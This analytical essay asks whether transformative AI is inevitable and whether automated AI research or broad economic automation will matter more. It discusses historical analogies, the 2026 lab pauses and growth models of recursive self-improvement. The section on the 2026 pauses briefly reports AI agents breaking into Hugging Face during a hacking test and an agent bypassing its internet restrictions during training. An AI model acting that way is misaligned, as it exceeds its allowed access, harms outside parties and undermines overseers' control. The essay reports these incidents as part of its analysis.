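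Most ideas are not important, though, and researchers concentrate on those that seem important. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If a discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are the ones whose importance people recognize only afterwards.

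Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more favorable to Merton. They searched over 40 million articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations, and found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. But two papers can displace the same earlier work without containing the same discovery, so this is a loose test.

By Clancy's distinction, making a language model a hundred times larger was a fragile idea in 2019, because few people expected much to come of it. By the end of 2023, every large technology company wanted a model that size. OpenAI's early models therefore probably changed the timing of AI progress more than any single laboratory can now.

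### A stream in a valley

Kurzweil's view has acquired a more forceful form from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. All three used to work at Epoch AI, which Tamay Besiroglu co-founded, according to Fortune. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will reach the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

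1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which people can develop them.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. People can't permanently give up a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers will offer such an advantage.

They conclude that full automation is coming whatever anyone decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

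Their evidence that inventions come soon after they become possible includes the telephone and the modern process for making aluminum, which an American and a Frenchman discovered separately in 1886. They also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and the concept of zero despite having had no contact for over 10,000 years. Their most relevant example is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough computing power to train such a model around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

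Two years is fast, but OpenAI was the company trying hardest, so its speed doesn't show that anyone else was about to succeed. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, Google announced a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. By then Google had seen ChatGPT's success and reorganized its AI research in response. Without OpenAI's example the gap would have been longer, though nobody knows by how much.

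Barnett and colleagues also allow people more influence over technology than their metaphor suggests. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so they must believe that effort changes when a technology arrives.

If the rewards are as large as they think, companies will pay people to build general AI on purpose, so their argument doesn't make transformative AI a by-product of general progress either. This is the weaker position Kurzweil could take, that effort matters but someone will always supply it.

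Three weeks after the essay appeared, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, published a point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism*. He argues that people often have the prerequisites for an invention and don't use them. Mesoamericans, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. Historians usually blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed the carts themselves. He also points out that Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technologies in general and end with one about only those that offer a decisive advantage. Anyone can then explain away a late invention by saying that it can't have been decisive.

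The second premise is hard to test because, with hindsight, it is nearly always possible to find a missing ingredient that explains why an invention came late. The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, is an example. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Brian Potter, who writes about technological progress, as saying that the maser's scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. This looks like a clear counterexample, but a believer in inevitability can say that radar was the missing ingredient. Wartime radar had taught a generation of physicists to work with microwaves, and soon afterwards Townes and two Soviet physicists independently had the same idea at about the same time.

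Drago's example of steering is the AI industry. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence for "decades" is that experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020, but they would also have done that if their earlier forecasts had been wrong from the start.

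Kulveit makes a different objection, that humanity's ability to coordinate can improve. An agreement to leave a technology alone might be possible later even if it was impossible in 1950.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Lists of discoveries contain only things that somebody discovered, so they are biased toward making discoveries look inevitable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has tried to collect the opposite cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others.

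AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated. One form of geoengineering would use aircraft to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had approval.

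AI Impacts' own main doubt is that it isn't clear who had an incentive to build these technologies. An oil company that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by saving thousands of extra lives. Barnett and colleagues also point out that coal and gas do the same job as nuclear power. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

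None of these cases refutes the claim about decisive advantages, but they show that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that delay can cause further delay. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Then opponents and regulators reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn and nuclear power stayed expensive. Geoengineering faces a similar problem, since its opponents say nobody has shown that it is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments.

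A taboo like the one on geoengineering seems unlikely to work on AI. That taboo worked because the research community was small and had hardly started, while AI already employs many people who have built careers on it.

### The atomic bomb

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control a technology, because nuclear weapons have no substitute. Nuclear weapons are also a good test of timing, because everyone learned of the basic discovery at the same time.

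Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938 and published their result in January. Physicists in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks. By spring, a group in Paris had shown that each split releases neutrons that could split more atoms, so a chain reaction was conceivable. Scientists in Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all saw that a bomb might be possible.

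| Country | First nuclear test |
|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 |
| Britain | October 1952 |
| France | February 1960 |
| China | October 1964 |

Fear of a German bomb drove the American program, the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Germany had discovered fission first and had some of the best physicists, but its officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

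The Manhattan Project probably brought the first atomic bomb forward by much more than the just over four years between the American and Soviet tests. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, so the stolen design may have saved them about two years.

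They also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Stalin had been funding a fairly small program since 1943 but made it a top priority only in August 1945. That same month, the US government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, which helped other countries avoid dead ends. Without the Manhattan Project, some government would have had to spend a fortune on something that might have been impossible, probably in peacetime. The bomb might have taken ten or twenty years longer.

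The bomb did spread, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the date it was first built also mattered. If nobody had built one until 1960, the war against Japan would have ended differently, and some other country might have been first. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the war as a possible case of people failing to pursue something in their interest, though AI Impacts has not investigated this case.

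### Four months behind

In AI the followers are much closer. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap doesn't show that the world would have the same AI four months later if the closed laboratories had never existed, just as the 1949 test doesn't show that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by four years.

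OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek caught up four months later, releasing its own in January 2025. OpenAI had hidden the model's full reasoning and kept its training method secret, but it had announced that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it gave better results. DeepSeek's researchers still had to find a method, which was a considerable achievement, but they knew that one existed and did not have to persuade anyone that the search was worth the money. Other followers have saved more effort by training their models on a leading model's answers.

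DeepSeek is also pursuing AGI, so the lag compares some dedicated projects with others. To estimate the effect of dedicated research as a whole, we would need to know how much later companies that only wanted better search engines, translation and advertising would have built something similar. Google's choice to use BERT for search suggests that the delay could easily have been many years.

The short lag is still informative about a single laboratory in 2026. If the leader closed tomorrow, its rivals would have everything it has published or demonstrated, and they would probably pass its best model within months.

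### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which also had security incidents, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

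OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

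These decisions show that a company can stop its own work despite strong commercial reasons to continue, but not that it can slow the field. Within days of the news about OpenAI's September pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, according to 9to5Google.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes the counterfactual test company policy. If a rival is just behind, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing and would delay the technology very little. The reasoning is sound for one company, but every company can reason the same way. Ten laboratories could each conclude that the technology would arrive less than three months later without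 them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps to address this problem: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can accept on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. So Amodei evidently thinks the leading companies could slow AI down together but Anthropic could not do it alone.

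His plan depends on the cooperation of companies and governments that may not want it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, neither of which limits how fast companies can develop AI.

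We can't learn much from any of the pauses about how far a few laboratories control when transformative AI arrives. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's capabilities index, two weeks of lost progress comes to about half a point, which is too little to detect given the irregular timing of new releases. The summer pause also covered only part of the training, and a company's researchers can spend two weeks preparing the next experiments and then catch up. Most importantly, the followers were about four months behind, so if the leaders stop for two weeks, the followers still have more than three months of existing work to copy.

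If all the leading companies stopped for a year, the pause would help show how much they had been speeding up AI. By about the fifth month, the developers of open-weight models would have nothing left to imitate. If these developers kept improving at the old rate, the leaders had been bringing AI forward by only a few months. If they stalled near the level at which the leaders had stopped, much of their earlier speed had come from imitating the leaders.

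## Will automated AI research or automation of the wider economy bring the larger change?

The leading AI companies now use their models to write software and run experiments for the next models. Some people expect this to matter more than anything else AI does. They argue that once AI can do all of AI research, each model will help build a better one, and progress will become extremely fast while most offices and factories still look much as they do now. Others expect AI to transform society by spreading through ordinary jobs. They expect revenue from that work to pay for the chips, power plants and data that later models need. AI would then be one more of Kurzweil's intersecting revolutions and would help drive the others.

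In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a series of mathematical models of this research loop and concluded that Good was too sure. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would slow even though human researchers no longer hold it back.

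### When does the loop speed up?

Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when better methods get the same result from half the compute. Let *R* be research effort. A standard model of research, adapted from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{growth rate of } A = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

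The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at once. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is large, raising *A* by another 1% takes much more effort when *A* is high.

If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays constant and the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*:

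$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call *r* the returns to R&D (research and development). Doubling research inputs eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power *r*.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. The table shows what happens next on either side of the threshold.

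| λ | β | *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 months | 1.3 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the equation gives infinite efficiency after just over three years, like the equations Kurzweil set aside in 2005. Real software must reach some limit before then. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to that limit, as well as *r* and the size of the first speed-up when AI takes over the research.

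The first speed-up can bring a large change even if *r* is below 1 and the loop can't keep accelerating. If automation multiplied research effort 100-fold overnight, a λ of 0.5 would make progress ten times as fast at first. With β at 0.75, progress would then gradually slow down, but by the time it returned to its old pace, software would be 10,000 times as efficient.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in March 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off such an explosion through better software alone. The available figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard but uncertain estimate that software efficiency has tripled each year, and assume that research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* exactly at the threshold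 of 1.

### Experiments need chips

So far the model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before can't run a million times as many tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research effort into research compute, *K*, and the labor of people or AI, *L*:

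$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labor can replace compute. Enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1. For example, if σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight and start at one unit, ten times as much labor raises research effort by 82%, and unlimited labor only doubles it.

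The condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips changes accordingly:

| Can labor replace compute? | Condition |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Partly (σ exactly 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

With σ at 1 and equal weights, the fast case in the earlier table drops below the threshold, because half of 0.75 is less than 0.5. When labor is a poor substitute for compute, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning proportional improvements get easier as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

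A lot depends on σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor and compute replace each other easily.

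But the largest models also grew much larger over those years, so testing whether an idea works at full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of how much compute it had, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

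The two estimates give opposite answers, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

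People who expect an explosion can answer that good researchers waste fewer experiments. They choose better ones, run them on small models and extrapolate. This should help, but some improvements appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which *T* is training compute and capability is

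$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better software raises capability only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, automated researchers could keep inventing better methods, but these would not raise capability until somebody built more chips.

### The argument for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the opposing case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025). They began with the sources of past growth.

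Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms. Erdil and Barnett added about the same amount for public research, which has a smaller budget but larger benefits to everyone else. The total of 0.4 points is about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more and better equipment per worker, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management, practice on the job and the spread of knowledge between firms.

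Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and employers pay about 20 times as much for labor in general as for research labor. Erdil and Barnett argued that if you could automate one thing, you would choose what people pay most for. The much larger economy that resulted could then build more equipment and learn from using it, and they thought growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

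Research probably accounts for more than a fifth of the growth in output per hour, because firms buy much of their new equipment in response to inventions. In the standard growth model, capital eventually grows along with technology. If workers receive 60% of national income, 0.4 points of technological progress raise output per hour by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points, which is about a third of the growth. Other causes still account for most of it, so the argument is weaker but still holds.

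A bigger problem is that these shares come from a period when research effort grew slowly, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if it grew a thousandfold in a few years. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect broad automation to add more and to come first.

They expect this order because they think research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running long studies with other people. They argued that an AI that can do all this could already do most other jobs.

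Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI research was a special case. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about a 50% chance of a software-only explosion if researchers' effort is the only input. But experimental compute and software efficiency in AI have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which Erdil and Barnett took as a sign that progress also needs experiments. They cited an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited labor could raise research effort only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett called the evidence low in quality, and nobody knows whether a figure for factories applies to AI laboratories.

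### Which jobs go first?

AI research mostly happens on computers, so the medical scientist is a poor comparison. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own researchers before other workers, such as accountants.

AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a company with a limited supply of expensive AI workers would want to use them for research first. Failure is also more acceptable in research than in work such as surgery, because one good idea may be valuable even if 99 others fail. Few rules require a person to do AI research. AI companies also know this job better than any other and have years of their own code and records to train on.

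The reply also argues that the strategic effects may matter more than the share of economic growth. A country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons could gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the second became richer. The reply adds that automated research could improve chips as well as software, which would relax the limit that Erdil and Barnett emphasize. However, better chips still have to be manufactured, so this feedback loop would run more slowly than one involving only software.

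Both sides expect AI to do nearly everything eventually, but they disagree about what will happen before then. In the discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the website LessWrong, one of its two authors said he believed AI would match or surpass people in virtually every domain, and that this did not undermine his argument.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

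Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Cunningham and colleagues cite the document's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither number is a measure of research progress. An engineer may specify, correct and approve code that Claude wrote, and eight times as many lines may do much less than eight times as much. Reading it all takes time too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which compared the situation to Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

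$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the engineer's work overall goes 1.8 times as fast. To speed it up much more, AI has to take over more of the tasks that still need a human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of automated research, in which better technology both increases the AI research done per chip and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

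The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI would require new ideas. But Anthropic also has some evidence about judgment. In its comparisons of research decisions, a model from April 2026 did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, the company chose the decisions and ran the comparison itself.

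In September Anthropic published a broader measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

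"Leads" is a strong word for working under supervision on a task that somebody else chose. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on internal messages and documents. The share could also rise without much effect on progress. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main platform at any one time in August, and some were probably doing jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by measurement alone.

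OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would take a few days to finish, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

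If automated research were already speeding up AI a great deal, models should be improving faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls an upward curve in test results the clearest possible signal of an acceleration. Epoch AI's capabilities index does show a faster trend, but it began in early 2024, before AI agents could do much research, so something else must have started it. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. The index could also lag, since work that Claude led in August will mostly affect later models.

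### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop using the same index. Each tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, those seven points must in turn triple research effort to keep the loop going, which means about 15% more research effort for each point.

They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

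$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point, well short of 15%.

The engineers' estimate was probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because laboratories spend heavily on compute. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, and labor and compute can partly substitute for each other, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

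The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues an estimate that better methods cut the compute requirement for frontier-scale models only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still triple, *r* falls to about 0.8 and the threshold rises to 18%. If methods improve tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the 9% estimate. So someone who accepts both the fastest estimate of software progress and the engineers' own reports could conclude that the loop is already accelerating. I put little weight on that combination because it uses the most favorable figure for both, and the return could rise anyway as models get better.

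A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could also speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary speedups because AI does best at tasks where a program can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster.

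For the same reason, AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving as fast at other work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. Better methods for training a model on mathematics may do little to help one run a hospital ward, where good data is scarce and nobody can score the results automatically. If he is right, automated AI research could be very fast and still transform much less than its supporters expect.

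### Two loops that add up

People usually present the two accounts as rivals, but the loops can run together. In the fullest model that Cunningham and colleagues built, AI progress keeps accelerating if

$$L_{\text{research}} + L_{\text{training}} + L_{\text{experiments}} > 1$$

The first term is the strength of the loop in which better AI improves software. The second and third are the strengths of the loops in which income from better AI pays for more training compute and data, and for more research compute. At 9% a point, the first loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the other two, which nobody has yet estimated, would have to add 0.4 between them for the total to reach 1. At 3% a point, they would have to add 0.8.

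Surveys of firms suggest that automation of the wider economy has brought little change so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026, reported in Cunningham and colleagues) surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a useful gain but far smaller than an industrial revolution would bring.

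However, AI companies don't have to wait for the wider economy to automate. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors have provided most of the money they spend. They can therefore keep funding AI progress based on what investors expect AI to earn, at least until investors lose patience. Slow adoption by firms is therefore weaker evidence against rapid AI progress than it first appears, but it is good evidence that broad automation has barely begun.

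Shortages of chips and power could hold back both loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considered a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI down, but thought it unlikely because progress had shown no sign of flattening. That is a weak reason for confidence, since a company can grow at full speed until it runs out of electricity.

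A chip shortage would probably slow automation of the wider economy more than AI research at first. Replacing millions of office workers takes a great many chips, while a company with too few can reserve them for the research it values most. But if the pace of that research depends on experiments, which also need chips, the shortage would soon slow it too, and the company would need the rest of the economy to produce more chips.

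### Findings that would favor each side

The most direct test would be to randomly assign different amounts of labor and compute to research teams within a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, automated research could make much progress on existing chips. If it achieved almost nothing, Erdil and Barnett would be right that compute is the bottleneck.

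Forethought's case would also look much stronger if a laboratory's software progress kept accelerating while its research compute stayed the same, and if the resulting models were better at work that nobody had trained them to do. A rising share of research "led" by Claude would not be enough, because that share could reach 90% while the tasks left to people still limited the speed of research.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to cause large, visible changes in ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Their case would be stronger if firms in many industries began to report big gains in output while AI laboratories still depended on human researchers. If a laboratory instead automates its research completely while most executives still see no effect on their firms, Erdil and Barnett will have been wrong about which comes first, though broad automation could still be the larger change.
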